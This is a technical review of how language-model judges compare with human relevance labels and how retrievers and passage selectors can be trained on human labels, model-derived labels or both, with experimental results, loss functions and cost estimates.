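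There is more evidence for a related bias towards rankings that models produce. Mohtadi and Demartini cite experiments in which judge models tended to prefer runs from other language models, and Arabzadeh and Clarke cite another in which judges favoured retrievers that use a language model to reorder their results. Both findings could arise without a preference for model-written text. If the ranking model and the judge misread a passage in the same way, the mistake raises the retriever's score even if people wrote every passage. Evaluation becomes circular for the same reason when a retriever is trained on labels from the judge that grades it.

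The two explanations need different tests. To check for a preference for model-written text, a developer can have a model rewrite passages by people, have someone confirm that the facts are the same, and have the judge grade both versions. If the rewritten versions get higher grades, the judge is rewarding style. To check for shared misreadings, the developer can compare how often the judge wrongly accepts documents from each retriever. An error rate of 10% for every retriever does little harm to the ranking, but rates of 5% for keyword search and 20% for retrievers that use a language model could reverse it.

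### Errors in the human labels

Some apparent mistakes by judge models come from gaps in the human labels. TREC's labels have less of this problem than MS MARCO's, because a 0 means an assessor judged the passage irrelevant. But assessors only grade passages that some run ranked near the top. A new retriever may find good passages that earlier ones missed, and Arabzadeh and Clarke point out that such gaps make newer retrievers look worse than they are. A judge model can fill the gaps cheaply, although its leniency may then give the new retriever too much credit.

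The gaps are probably small if the assessors know the collection well. Fernandes and colleagues let their four experts, who had helped curate the documents, add relevant ones missing from the list. The experts added only seven, but they had to remember a document or go looking for it to add it.

Assessors also misread passages they did see. *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval* (Benescu and de Jong, 2026) used the 2019 Deep Learning track to compare judges that reason before grading with judges that don't. The language-model judges did no better than ordinary dense retrievers when measured against the human labels. But Benescu and de Jong examined the passages that the reasoning judge had accepted and people had rejected, and concluded that people had mislabelled most of them. The assessors had apparently relied on how similar a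 passage looked to the query and missed answers that took some thought to recognise.

If they are right, a judge scored against human labels can be penalised for reading more carefully than the assessor did. But examining only the passages that the judge accepted and people rejected can't show which side makes more mistakes overall, because the judge may be just as careless with passages it rejects.

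People can also grade too generously. Upadhyay and colleagues looked at passages from the same track that people graded 3 and GPT-4o graded 0. For the query "what is the daily life of thai people", one passage describes the stripes of the Thai flag and what the colours mean. For "medicare's definition of mechanical ventilation", another describes CPAP, a treatment that uses a mask to keep a sleeper's airway open. Upadhyay and colleagues think GPT-4o was right both times.

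Mohtadi and Demartini count the same two queries as model failures. In their reading, the models applied rules that were too narrow, while people accepted several ways of describing Thai life and accepted passages about CPAP coverage because they fit how Medicare frames the subject. Each interpretation may be right for different passages. A page that explains which breathing treatments Medicare covers is a reasonable result for the Medicare query. But the CPAP passage that Upadhyay and colleagues quote mentions neither Medicare nor a definition of ventilation, and it is hard to see why it was rated 3. The flag passage is no better. These labels look like human errors, but other disagreements on the two queries may not be.

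### Whether disagreements fall on documents that divide people

A model judge's disagreements with people are weak evidence against it if they are mostly about documents that people also disagree about. Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, tested this idea on political texts rather than search results. They took yes-or-no labelling tasks from 14 published studies, such as deciding whether a text is about fiscal policy, with 100 texts each. The three researchers and 13 models labelled every text using the same written rules.

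They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. In the seven tasks on which people agreed more, alpha was 0.61 among the people and ranged from 0.47 to 0.64 between people and models, leaving out the oldest model. In the other seven tasks, it was 0.28 among the people and ranged from 0.29 to 0.44 between people and models.

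They then compared the models with one person at a time, grouping the texts by whether the other two people agreed. In the more reliable tasks, the models differed from the third person on about 11% of texts where the other two agreed and 34% of texts where they disagreed. In the less reliable tasks, the figures were 19% and 35%. The 11% and 19% aren't all model errors, because the third person sometimes disagreed with the other two. The published agreement rates imply that this happened on about 8% of the texts where the other two agreed in the more reliable tasks and 19% in the less reliable ones.

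Better rules improved agreement among people and between people and some models. For one task with low agreement, Nakamura and colleagues wrote clearer definitions and added guidance for mixed cases. Alpha among people rose from 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached between 0.54 and 0.64 with people. Two small models got worse, perhaps because the longer rules were harder for them to follow. However, GPT-5.5 helped draft the original rules, which may have made them easier for models to apply.

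Fernandes and colleagues found an exception with search results. Their four experts gave the same grade to 54% of the documents, while for 18%, one expert chose "irrelevant" and another "relevant". When all the experts who judged a document called it irrelevant, gpt-5-mini agreed only 51–53% of the time, depending on the prompt, and DeepSeek-V3.2 agreed 76–77% of the time. When the experts all called a document relevant, gpt-5-mini agreed about 85% of the time. Much of gpt-5-mini's leniency was therefore on documents that the experts agreed were irrelevant.

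The comparison wasn't quite equal. The experts saw each document's title and summary, knew the collection, and had discussed the grading rules at a meeting, while the models got only the text and a short prompt. When the experts all agreed, they may have been relying on shared knowledge that nobody had written down, and better instructions might have brought gpt-5-mini closer to them.

People would disagree about some queries no matter how well they knew the collection. One query means "rules of procedure". The court has its own rules, its training institute has another set, and many later acts amend one or the other. An expert can reasonably accept all of these documents or only the court's own rules.

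Mohtadi and Demartini looked for the kinds of query on which four judge models differ most from people. They represented each query-passage pair as a single vector, grouped similar pairs, and compared the judges' labels with the human labels within each group. The queries with the most uneven agreement were often definitional, policy-related, or ambiguous. Some of the disagreements were clearly the judges' mistakes. For example, models interpreted "nonconformity" as social opposition in a query about earth science, where the word means a gap between layers of rock.

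This list is useful for choosing which queries to check first, but it is weak evidence about causes. It contains the ten queries from each of two years with the largest difference between their best and worst groups. That difference can be large by chance when a group contains only a few of the query's passages.

Mohtadi and Demartini measured agreement with Gwet's AC1 because kappa can fall to near zero when almost all documents are irrelevant, even if the two sides agree on most of them. But AC1 can be misleadingly high in the same situation. If a person and a model judge each mark five out of 100 documents as relevant, with none in common, kappa is −0.05 and AC1 is 0.89.

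### Sorting a sample of disagreements

A developer can find out how much of the disagreement in a particular collection comes from each side by having people reread a sample.

1. **Draw the sample from both directions.** Documents that the judge accepted and people rejected need a separate sample from those that people accepted and the judge rejected, because the causes differ. Suppose there are 2,000 of the former and 500 of the latter, and the readers check 100 of each. If they find 40 human errors in the first sample and 10 in the second, the estimate is 800 plus 50, or 34% of all disagreements. Simply pooling the samples would give 25%. Mixing in some documents on which the judge and people agreed also reveals errors they have in common.

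2. **Write down what the searcher wants before anyone rereads.** For the cruise query, the note might say that the searcher has just missed the ship and wants to know what to do, and that information about costs counts as a partial answer. If the query supports two different needs, the note should describe both. When the search service has real users, its logs may show which need is more common, for example through the queries people type next. Clicks alone are weaker evidence, because people tend to click on what is ranked high.

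3. **Hide the earlier labels.** Fernandes and colleagues describe another Brazilian collection in which an expert reviewed a model's grades and agreed with all of them. They mention the view of that collection's creators that people who check existing labels tend to go along with them. At least two readers should grade each document independently and copy out the sentence that answers the query, if there is one. This makes it harder to accept a document merely because it is on topic, or to reject one without reading it through.

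4. **Sort the results.** If the readers agree with each other and with the judge, the original label is probably a human error. If they agree with each other and with the original label, the judge is probably wrong. If they disagree with each other, or each grade fits a different need in the note, the document is ambiguous. A third reader can settle slips of attention, but shouldn't cast a deciding vote on a document that has two defensible grades.

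5. **Look for the cause of the judge's errors.** Removing the query's words from an irrelevant passage shows whether they misled the judge, and rewriting the passage in a plainer style shows whether fluency did. Adding the note from step 2 to the prompt shows whether the judge merely lacked instructions. Running several different judge models is also informative. In the political texts, models disagreed with one another about three times as much when people were split, so a document on which capable judges all agree but contradict the human label is a good candidate for an error on one side.

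6. **Score the retrievers with the ambiguous documents counted both ways.** Nakamura and colleagues suggest a similar range for averages of yes-or-no labels. If a retriever's top ten contains four clearly relevant documents, four clearly irrelevant ones and two ambiguous ones, between 40% and 60% of its results are relevant. A second retriever with a range of 70% to 80% is better on any reading of the queries. If its range is 50% to 70%, the order may depend on what the searchers meant, and correcting more labels won't settle it.

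## Training a retriever on human labels, model-derived labels or both

A developer can reread a sample of disagreements to judge how much to trust each source of labels. But a retriever may train on hundreds of thousands of queries, too many to reread. The developer still has to decide which source should supply most of the labels and, if using both, whether to train on them together or one after the other.

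### Adding a model's choices to human labels

When Yu and colleagues built AAR, they trained a dense retriever called ANCE on about 148,000 MS MARCO queries and compared three sets of positive examples. The first set contained the passages people had marked, the second contained the two passages per query that Flan-T5 attended to most, and the third combined both. Several language models then used the retrieved passages to answer questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Answers were most accurate when the retriever was trained on the combined set, less accurate with the model's choices alone, and least accurate with the human labels alone.

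The experiment shows that a model's choices can improve a retriever already trained on human labels, but not that those choices are better training data than human labels, or what they can do on their own. ANCE had already learned from MS MARCO's human labels, so, as Yu and colleagues point out, training it on them again may have been meaningless. For the same reason, the retriever trained on "the model's choices alone" had learned from both sources, starting with the human labels.

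The improvement was also small. Training on the combined positives raised accuracy over the original ANCE from 43.0% to 44.8% for the smallest reading model and from 61.6% to 62.2% for the largest, InstructGPT. With 1,531 test questions, those gains amount to roughly 28 and 9 more correct answers.

Early in training, ANCE's mean reciprocal rank on MS MARCO's human labels fell sharply, which Yu and colleagues take as a sign that people and models prefer very different documents. But a query's score halves if the passage marked relevant drops from first place to second behind an equally good unmarked one. As training continued, the reading model's answers to MS MARCO questions gradually improved, and eventually its MMLU answers did too, so the early drop was a poor predictor of how useful the retriever would become to a reading model.

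### Three kinds of labels from the same candidates

Zhang, Tang and colleagues trained a retriever on model-derived labels alone, which AAR's comparison lacked. They took about 500,000 MS MARCO queries and gave each labelling method the same candidates. One set of labels came from people. Another was Qwen-2.5-32B's selection of useful passages, and the third came from REPLUG's likelihood method. These are the retrievers' mean reciprocal ranks over the top ten results (MRR@10, multiplied by 100) on human-labelled MS MARCO queries:

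| Training labels | MRR@10 |
|---|---|
| Human | 38.6 |
| Qwen's selection | 35.3 |
| REPLUG | 33.8 |
| Qwen's selection, then 20% of the human labels | 38.2 |
| Qwen's selection, then all the human labels | 39.3 |
| Qwen's selection and human labels mixed in one stage | 33.2 |

Retrievers trained on human labels scored higher than those trained on either kind of model-derived label, but the test favours human labels because the same kind of editor labelled the test passages. Qwen selected about three passages per query, usually including the one the editor had marked. A retriever that ranked all three at the top in random order would average only 0.61 for that query, even if all three answered the question equally well. This may explain part of the 3.3-point gap, so Zhang, Tang and colleagues also scored the same retrievers on labels made by a model.

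Training on Qwen's labels and then on a fifth of the human labels, or about 100,000 queries, recovered 2.9 of the 3.3 points. Training on Qwen's labels and then on all the human labels gave a better score than training on human labels alone. This suggests that Qwen's labels contain information that the human labels lack, although some of the gain could come from longer training.

Mixing human labels and Qwen's labels in one stage was worse than using either alone, probably because the labels conflict. A passage like the one about who pays is a hard negative for a query with human labels, so the retriever learns to rank it low, but nearly the same passage is a positive for a similar query with Qwen's labels. Training in two stages keeps the labels consistent within each stage and puts the ones that match the test last.

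AAR trained on human labels first, the opposite order, and its score on human labels fell. Both results would make sense if a retriever's rankings mostly follow the labels it was trained on last. A developer could check this by training in both orders on the same data. But a retriever serving a language model shouldn't necessarily finish with model-derived labels, because Zhang, Tang and colleagues report that finishing with all the human labels also significantly improved RAG results.

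### Results outside MS MARCO

The order changed on BEIR, a collection of test sets covering subjects and query types the retrievers weren't trained on, such as medical and financial questions. The retriever trained on Qwen's selection averaged 45.3, compared with 43.1 for the one trained on human labels and 38.4 for REPLUG. BEIR's labels don't come from Qwen, so the lead can't be due to a test that favours Qwen's own choices.

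Gaps in the human labels may explain it. A retriever trained on MS MARCO learns to rank many good passages low because of these gaps. This lowers its scores only slightly on MS MARCO's own test queries, because their labels have the same gaps, but could lower them more on another collection. The retriever may also have learned preferences that help only on MS MARCO, such as for passages that open with the answer.

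REPLUG's low score shows that model-derived labels don't always transfer well. Its weights depend on the wording of one reference answer, so the retriever may learn how MS MARCO's editors phrase answers rather than what makes a passage useful.

To find out how much the gaps in the human labels matter, a developer could keep the human positives and drop every negative that Qwen selected. If the BEIR score rises to about 45, the main problem was good passages used as negatives. If it stays near 43, Qwen's positives must help in some other way.

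The advantage on new subjects seems to carry over to generated answers. In the published version of the study, *Utility-Focused LLM Annotation for Retrieval and Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested RAG on MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA (whose questions require facts from more than one passage). They report better results with model-made labels than with human labels alone or with labels based on answer quality. However, they conclude that within MS MARCO, model-made labels alone don't replace human ones.

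### Training with several positives per query

The InfoNCE loss takes one positive per query, whereas Qwen selected an average of 2.9, and some of those were probably wrong. How much harm a wrong positive does depends on how the loss combines them. Let $P_i$ be the share of positive $i$ when the scores of all $m$ positives and all the negatives go through a softmax. Two ways of extending InfoNCE are

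$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}=-\frac1m\log\prod_{i=1}^{m}P_i,\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}=-\log\sum_{i=1}^{m}P_i$$

The joint loss multiplies the positives' shares, so one positive with a tiny share makes the product tiny and the loss high. Since the shares of all the passages add up to one, the joint loss is lowest when each of the $m$ positives has a share of $1/m$. The summed loss is low whenever the positives' combined share is close to one, even if one positive has most of it.

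The derivatives show what each loss does in training. A training step pushes the score $s_i$ of a positive by an amount proportional to

$$-\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{joint}}}{\partial s_i}=\frac1m-P_i,\qquad -\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{sum}}}{\partial s_i}=\frac{P_i}{S}\,(1-S)$$

where $S$ is the sum of the positives' shares. Both losses push each negative down in proportion to its own share. But the joint loss pushes hardest on the positive with the lowest score, while the summed loss pushes hardest on the one with the highest.

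Suppose a model labels the who-pays passage as useful, which is correct, and also labels a packing list as useful, which is not. A passage about cabin sizes is the negative. With invented scores, the pushes are:

| Passage | Score | Share | Push with joint loss | Push with summed loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays (correct positive) | 2 | 0.67 | −0.17 | +0.22 |
| Packing list (wrong positive) | 0 | 0.09 | +0.41 | +0.03 |
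| Cabin sizes (negative) | 1 | 0.24 | −0.24 | −0.24 |

The joint loss raises the packing list's score and lowers the who-pays passage's score, because the loss is lowest when each has a share of one half. The summed loss raises the who-pays passage's score about seven times as strongly as the packing list's, so the wrong label does little harm.

This protection depends on the retriever already scoring the correct positive higher. If the two scores were swapped, the summed loss would push the packing list up seven times as hard as the who-pays passage. A good passage in unfamiliar wording may also start with a low score and get almost no push, even though the retriever needs training on such passages.

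Experiments confirm that the summed loss has weaknesses too. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Dense Retrievers with Multiple Positive Passages*, compared several losses on Natural Questions, MS MARCO and BEIR, using either model-made labels alone or a mixture of human and model-made ones. The joint and summed losses were both sensitive to the quality of the positives. A pairwise loss gave the best results in most settings:

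$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{pair}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{d^{+}}\sum_{d^{-}}\exp\big(s(q,d^{-})-s(q,d^{+})\big)\Big)$$

The pairwise loss compares every positive $d^{+}$ with every negative $d^{-}$ and is high if any negative scores above any positive. In the cruise example, it pushes the packing list up by 0.67 and the who-pays passage by 0.09, so on this step a wrong positive gets an even stronger push than with the joint loss. But the pairwise loss never lowers one positive's score to raise another's, and its push weakens once all the positives score well above the negatives. Its good results may mean that most of the additional positives in these experiments deserved a higher rank, so that learning from all of them mattered more than ignoring the few wrong ones.

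Wang and colleagues also found that a much simpler method was reliable. In each pass through the data, it picks one of a query's positives at random, leaves out the others, and uses ordinary InfoNCE. This is a sensible first attempt because developers don't have to change the loss.

These results also suggest that mixing human and model-made labels in one stage needn't fail as it did for Zhang, Tang and colleagues. AAR's loss also compared individual pairs of positives and negatives, which may have helped its combined labels work. But Yu and colleagues evaluated AAR by a reading model's answers, while the mixed retriever's score of 33.2 was measured against human labels, so the loss can't fully explain the different outcomes.

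### Correcting the labels that already exist

A developer with plenty of human labels can use a model to correct them rather than replace them. *Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* (2025) describes RLHN, a method that looks for hard negatives that are actually relevant. It covers seven datasets from a large collection for training retrievers. Checking every hard negative with a strong model would be expensive, so a cheaper model checks them first and passes some on to a stronger one. According to *ARHN* (2026), the two models were GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

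When a training example contains a false negative, RLHN can then discard the whole example, remove only the false negative, or relabel that passage as a positive. Suppose the who-pays passage is a hard negative in an example whose positive is the port-agents passage. With scores of 2 for port agents, 1 for who pays and 0 for a packing list, training pushes the who-pays passage down by 0.24. Removing it from the negatives eliminates that push. Relabelling it gives it an upward push of 0.02 with the summed loss, or a much larger one with a loss that favours low-scoring positives.

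When a judge model marks a hard negative as relevant, removing the passage from the training data is safer than relabelling it as positive, unless a check by people shows that the judge is accurate on hard negatives. If the judge is wrong, removal loses one good negative, but relabelling trains the retriever to rank a useless passage high. Such mistakes are especially likely with hard negatives, which often repeat the query's words.

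Relabelling resembles Zhang, Tang and colleagues' method. Every candidate in their pool except the marked passage was a hard negative, so each additional passage Qwen selected went from hard negative to positive. But RLHN keeps the human positives, whereas Qwen left out the marked passage for about 15% of queries. Some of those omissions were probably mistakes, and keeping the marked passage would avoid them without extra labelling.

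*Hard Negatives, Hard Lessons* also reports that training on a few well-chosen datasets can work better than training on more, and that carelessly adding large amounts of data can make a retriever worse. A developer with several sets of labels should therefore check whether each one improves the results before paying to repair it. *ARHN* replaces the GPT models with open-source ones and bases relabelling on the answer to the query. Open-source models are useful when the documents are private, because the developer can run them without sending the text to another company.

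### Leaving the retriever alone

Some developers can't retrain their retriever, for instance because it is a commercial search engine. They can instead train a selector, a smaller model that chooses which retrieved passages the reading model gets.

*Bridging the Preference Gap between Retrievers and LLMs* (Ke, Kong and colleagues, 2024) introduces a selector called BGM. It takes the question and the top five passages and outputs a list of passage numbers, so it can drop, reorder or repeat passages, or select none.

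Training such a model requires examples of good lists, which no dataset provides, so Ke and colleagues made them with a greedy search. The search starts with no passages, repeatedly adds the one that most improves the reading model's answer, and stops when no further passage improves it. They first trained BGM to imitate these lists, then used reinforcement learning to reward it for its own lists based on the quality of the resulting answers.

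The second stage was necessary because accuracy on Natural Questions after the first stage alone was 39.4%, compared with 43.8% when the reading model got all five passages. Ke and colleagues attribute this to sparse training signals and the lack of training on the final answers. The search may also contribute. If it scores answers by exact match, each question scores either 0 or 1. Once one passage produces the right answer, a second can't improve the score, and if no single passage does, the list stays empty. The search would therefore leave out both of the invented passages about the ship's agent in Naples, which answer the question only together. BGM would then learn to choose at most one passage, even where a second would have helped.

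The full method outperformed the alternatives on four datasets, three of which are shown here. The Amazon task is to continue a user's book review from its opening. It is scored with BLEU, which measures how many word sequences the generated text shares with the real review.

| Passages given to the reading model | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | Amazon book reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.1% | 28.0% | 11.5 |
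| Retriever's top five | 43.8% | 25.8% | 8.8 |
| The same five, reranked by model feedback | 43.6% | 25.5% | 9.1 |
| Only the first passage after reranking | 42.0% | 32.7% | 11.5 |
| BGM's selection | 45.4% | 35.6% | 12.1 |

Reranking barely changed the answers, since the reading model still received all five passages. On HotpotQA, keeping only the first reranked passage gave about 70% of BGM's gain over reranking alone, without an 11-billion-parameter selector. On Natural Questions, keeping only one passage lowered accuracy, so a developer should try different list lengths before training anything. On the book reviews, where retrieval made results worse overall, BGM chose no passages for about 25,000 of the 41,331 test cases.

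BGM didn't transfer well to other tasks. A version trained to select passages for completing emails reached 35.6% on Natural Questions, eight points lower than when the reading model was given all the passages. BGM also did poorly with a reading model other than the one used to train it.

### Selecting with a smaller training set

Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *GainRAG*, trained a selector on much less data. For each question, they took 20 retrieved passages and one "pseudo-passage", a short background text that the reading model writes from its own knowledge. Llama-3-8B then scored how much each passage helped it produce the correct answer. The score starts from the probability of each token in the answer and adjusts it as follows:

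$$\tilde p(a_t\mid c,q)\;\propto\;p(a_t\mid c,q)\left(\frac{p(a_t\mid c,q)}{p(a_t\mid q)}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $a_t$ is the answer's next token, with the earlier tokens taken as given, $c$ is the passage and $q$ is the question. The fraction is above 1 if the passage makes the token more probable than it is without a passage. The exponent $\alpha$, which they set to 0.5, controls the size of the adjustment. They then calculated the answer's perplexity from the adjusted probabilities. A lower perplexity means a more helpful passage.

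The adjustment is meant to separate what the passage contributes from how well the model can answer without it. It probably matters less than this purpose suggests, because the selector only compares passages for the same question, and the unaided probability $p(a_t\mid q)$ is the same for all of them. With a one-token answer and only one alternative, the adjustment can't change the passages' order, though it can when there are more possible tokens. Removing it lowered the average score by 1.0 point on HotpotQA and 1.9 on 2WikiMultiHopQA, which are modest changes given 500 questions each.

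Jiang and colleagues started with about 24,000 questions and dropped those for which the best-scoring passage still led to a wrong answer. They trained the selector on the remaining 14,084, using a single graphics processor. For each question, the selector scores 100 retrieved passages and one pseudo-passage, and the reading model gets only the one with the highest score. Each result below is the average of two measures, whether the response contains the reference answer and how many words the two share.

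| Method | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Natural Questions | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No passage | 22.4 | 23.6 | 30.1 | 40.1 |
| Retriever's first passage | 32.5 | 22.6 | 37.5 | 34.2 |
| Ordinary reranker's first passage | 36.6 | 23.6 | 30.7 | 36.5 |
| GainRAG without pseudo-passages | 39.2 | 26.0 | 41.1 | 40.1 |
| GainRAG | 40.8 | 30.2 | 41.6 | 40.8 |

GainRAG's trained selector accounts for most of the improvement on Natural Questions, where an ordinary reranker made the answers worse. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, more of the improvement came from the pseudo-passages, which the selector chose about half the time. These contain no new evidence, so they can help the model recall a fact but can't correct an error in what it learned. On WebQuestions, GainRAG barely improved on using no passages, although some of its training questions came from that dataset.

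Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that picking one passage may miss combinations that help more. Any selector can also choose only from what the retriever found. A hundred candidates give it more to choose from than BGM's five, but scoring them adds time to every query, as does writing a pseudo-passage.

*Aligning Dense Retrievers with LLM Utility via Distillation* (2026) describes a way to avoid this delay when the developer can change the retriever. A slower model that reads the query and passage together first learns to predict how useful the passage is. It then scores the training passages, and the retriever learns to give them similar relative scores. The slower model runs only during training, so search is as fast as before. Unlike InfoNCE, this training doesn't treat all negatives as equally bad. In the cruise example, the port-agents passage could rank just below the who-pays passage,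 with the packing list far below both. But the retriever also learns the slower model's mistakes.

### What the labels cost

Zhang, Tang and colleagues estimate that labelling their roughly 500,000 queries would cost $1,369,910 with human annotators, $44,639 with REPLUG and $339 with Qwen's selection. Per query, this is about $2.70 for human annotators, 9 cents for REPLUG and less than a tenth of a cent for Qwen. REPLUG probably costs more than Qwen because it needs a known answer to every question. The human cost depends on what annotators charge, but even at a tenth of the estimated price, human labels would cost about 400 times as much as Qwen's.

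Labelling every query with Qwen and a fifth of them with people costs $274,321, nearly all of it for the human labels. This raises MRR@10 by 2.9 points over Qwen's labels alone, at about $94,000 per point. Having people label the other four-fifths costs another $1.1 million and adds 1.1 points, or about $1 million per point. The first fifth of the human labels is therefore roughly ten times as cost-effective as the rest, at least on a test that uses human labels.

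A fixed budget can pay for more labels per query or for labels on more queries. Wang and colleagues found that when labels are expensive, it is better to cover more queries. When labels are cheap, adding queries and adding positives per query both help. This suggests asking people for one good passage for each of many queries and having a model search for other good passages.

Retraining the part of a retriever that encodes documents adds to the expense of labels, because it requires recomputing the vectors for the whole collection. A selector avoids this but adds computation to every query. The selector may be cheaper for a large collection with few users, while a busy service will usually save money by training the retriever.

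### Which mix suits which situation

A model's stated selection is the best starting point for a new collection without labels, among the methods Zhang, Tang and colleagues compared. Their BEIR results are encouraging but don't test this case directly. The retrievers were trained on MS MARCO and then searched other collections, whereas a developer would normally label queries from the new collection itself. Qwen's candidates also always included the human-marked passage. In a new collection, the first retriever has to find the good passages before a model can label them, so it's worth collecting candidates with both keyword search and a dense retriever.

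The training queries should resemble the ones the finished system will get. Yu and colleagues tested AAR on zsRE, a set of questions that each ask for one fact about a person or thing. The reading model scored 77.2 with a retriever trained on a similar task and 75.1 with one trained on MS MARCO.

If there is money for some human labels, the evidence favours training on the model's labels first, then on the human labels. The 20% figure shouldn't be taken as a rule, because it meant 100,000 queries on MS MARCO but would mean only 1,000 for a company with 5,000 queries. That company could train with 250, 500 and 1,000 human-labelled queries and see whether the score is still rising before paying for more.

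A developer who has many human labels for the right kind of query has little reason to discard them. Adding a first training stage on model-made labels takes few extra resources and raised MRR@10 by 0.7 points on MS MARCO. Removing false negatives also takes few resources, and it may matter more if the retriever will also search unfamiliar collections. Training should normally end with the human labels when people will read the results. If only a language model will read them, the developer should try both orders and compare the model's answers.

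A selector makes most sense when the retriever can't change and the reading model will stay the same for a while. If the retriever often misses the useful passage, a selector can't help, and the developer needs a better retriever or more candidates. To check for this, the developer can take a few hundred questions with known answers, keep the ones the reading model can't answer unaided, and count how many of those have at least one retrieved passage with positive measured utility.

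## Choosing which model gives the feedback

The target model, which will later read the retrieved documents, is the obvious source of model-derived labels. But it may be expensive to run, or the attention weights and probabilities that some methods need may be unavailable. Labels can instead come from a much smaller model, which costs less to run, or from a stronger judge model, which makes fewer mistakes. If the retriever serves a search agent, a model that searches several times before it answers, the agent's searches can also supply labels.

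Experimental results seem to conflict on how much the choice of model matters. Yu and colleagues trained AAR on a small model's feedback and found that it helped a model 700 times as large. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found that models answered best from passages useful to themselves, and worst from passages useful to a different model.

### A small source model

AAR's source model was a version of Flan-T5 with 250 million parameters, and its largest target was InstructGPT, with 175 billion. On MMLU, the original retriever, ANCE, improved accuracy before any training on Flan-T5's feedback. The table lists that gain and AAR's further gain separately for all four reading models.

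| Reading model | No retrieval | Original ANCE | AAR | Gain from retrieval | Further gain from AAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5, 250 million | 36.1% | 43.0% | 44.8% | 6.9 | 1.8 |
| Flan-T5, 780 million | 44.8% | 49.2% | 50.4% | 4.4 | 1.2 |
| Flan-T5, 3 billion | 51.2% | 55.3% | 56.2% | 4.1 | 0.9 |
| InstructGPT, 175 billion | 60.2% | 61.6% | 62.2% | 1.4 | 0.6 |

Retrieval accounts for 70% to 82% of the total improvement. The rest shrinks as the reading model grows, and for InstructGPT it is small enough to be chance. Yu and colleagues also trained a version of AAR from another retriever, Contriever. InstructGPT's listed accuracy is 60.5% with the original Contriever and 61.5% with the trained version, but the scores for the original may be a copying mistake, because all five are identical to those listed elsewhere for InstructGPT with worked examples and no retrieval.

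AAR's most impressive result is on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly little-known people and things. InstructGPT's accuracy rose from 34.7% without retrieval to 52.0% with the version of AAR that started from ANCE. That gain includes the benefit of retrieval itself, so it doesn't show how much AAR improved on the original ANCE. The version that started from Contriever reached only 43.9% with the same source model, so the choice of starting retriever made a difference of eight points. AAR shows that a small model's feedback can be safe to use for a much larger one, and the feedback probably helps a little.

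### The target model itself

Yu and colleagues, who used attention as the feedback signal, found little reason to get feedback from the target model itself. Doing so didn't significantly improve MMLU accuracy and could triple the computation needed for training. Feedback from the 780-million-parameter Flan-T5 was no better than feedback from the smallest one for large target models, and worse for small ones.

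Measured utility gives a different picture. Zhang, Bi and colleagues found which of the top 20 retrieved passages were useful to each of four reading models, then gave each model the passages that were useful to another. These are the results for two models of similar size, with each one also reading the other's passages:

| Questions | Reading model | No passages | Useful to the other model | Human-marked | Useful to itself |
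|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | Llama-3.1-8B | 36.2% | 65.9% | 70.5% | 76.2% |
| Natural Questions | Qwen3-8B | 24.7% | 55.0% | 67.3% | 74.6% |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.5% | 90.0% | 90.7% | 95.8% |
| TriviaQA | Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 73.7% | 88.0% | 94.7% |
| MS MARCO, factual part | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.1% | 52.9% | 60.3% | 63.0% |
| MS MARCO, factual part | Qwen3-8B | 17.5% | 51.8% | 64.9% | 66.7% |

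The last column is an upper bound, because finding these passages requires the reference answers. The procedure also favours passages selected with the model being tested. It keeps a passage if the model answers correctly with it, then tests the same model on the same question with random sampling turned off. A passage that is only just enough to get the right answer from that model will usually be enough again, but may not be for a different model.

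Much of the poor transfer probably comes from questions with no passages. Llama answers 75.5% of the TriviaQA questions correctly on its own, so no passage counts as useful to it for those questions. Qwen3-8B answers fewer correctly on its own, but when it is given only the passages useful to Llama, it gets none for those questions. Its accuracy was 73.7% with Llama's passages, compared with 87.6% when it read all 20 retrieved passages.

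When Llama has useful passages for a question, they seem to help Qwen3-8B too. On TriviaQA, Llama's accuracy rose by 20.3 points with its own useful passages, so about 20% of the questions have at least one. Those passages raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy over the whole dataset by 14.5 points. If Qwen3-8B answered the other questions without passages, its accuracy rose by about 71 points on the questions that had them. The same calculation gives 76 points on Natural Questions and 78 on MS MARCO.

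These empty sets would do less harm in training, because a question without a useful passage would drop out of the training data. The finished retriever would still find passages for Qwen3-8B on every question. Zhang, Bi and colleagues gave the passages directly to the reading models instead of training a retriever on them, so a retriever trained on another model's feedback may perform better than their experiment suggests.

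This removes most of the apparent conflict with AAR. Some passage always gets the most attention, whether or not the model knows the answer, so AAR's labels had no such gaps. Yu and colleagues also asked whether a small model's feedback improves on an existing retriever, while Zhang, Bi and colleagues asked whether passages chosen by another model are as good as those a model chooses itself. A small model's feedback can improve on the existing retriever and still be worse than the target model's. Yu and colleagues couldn't make that comparison for InstructGPT because its attention weights weren't available.

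The family of the source model may also matter. On Natural Questions, Qwen3-14B scored 65.2% with passages useful to Qwen3-32B and 60.9% with passages useful to Llama. Qwen3-32B and Llama answer about the same share of the questions unaided, so the number of empty sets doesn't explain the difference. One possible explanation is that the two Qwen models are more likely to know the same facts.

### A stronger judge

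Zhang, Bi and colleagues repeated the transfer experiment with stated judgements. They had each model draft an answer and select the passages it labelled useful, then gave its selection to the other models. The choice of selector made little difference. On Natural Questions, Llama's accuracy was between 59.0% and 60.2% with all four selectors, whereas it ranged from 64.4% to 76.2% when passages were selected by measured utility.

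Zhang, Bi and colleagues report that models consistently did best with a stronger model's selections, but their detailed results show exceptions to this common pattern. On 2WikiQA, whose questions require several facts, Llama scored 36.4% with its own selections and 41.3% with Qwen3-32B's. But on MS MARCO, Qwen3-14B scored slightly higher with the selections of the smaller Qwen3-8B (45.7%) than with those of Qwen3-32B (44.7%).

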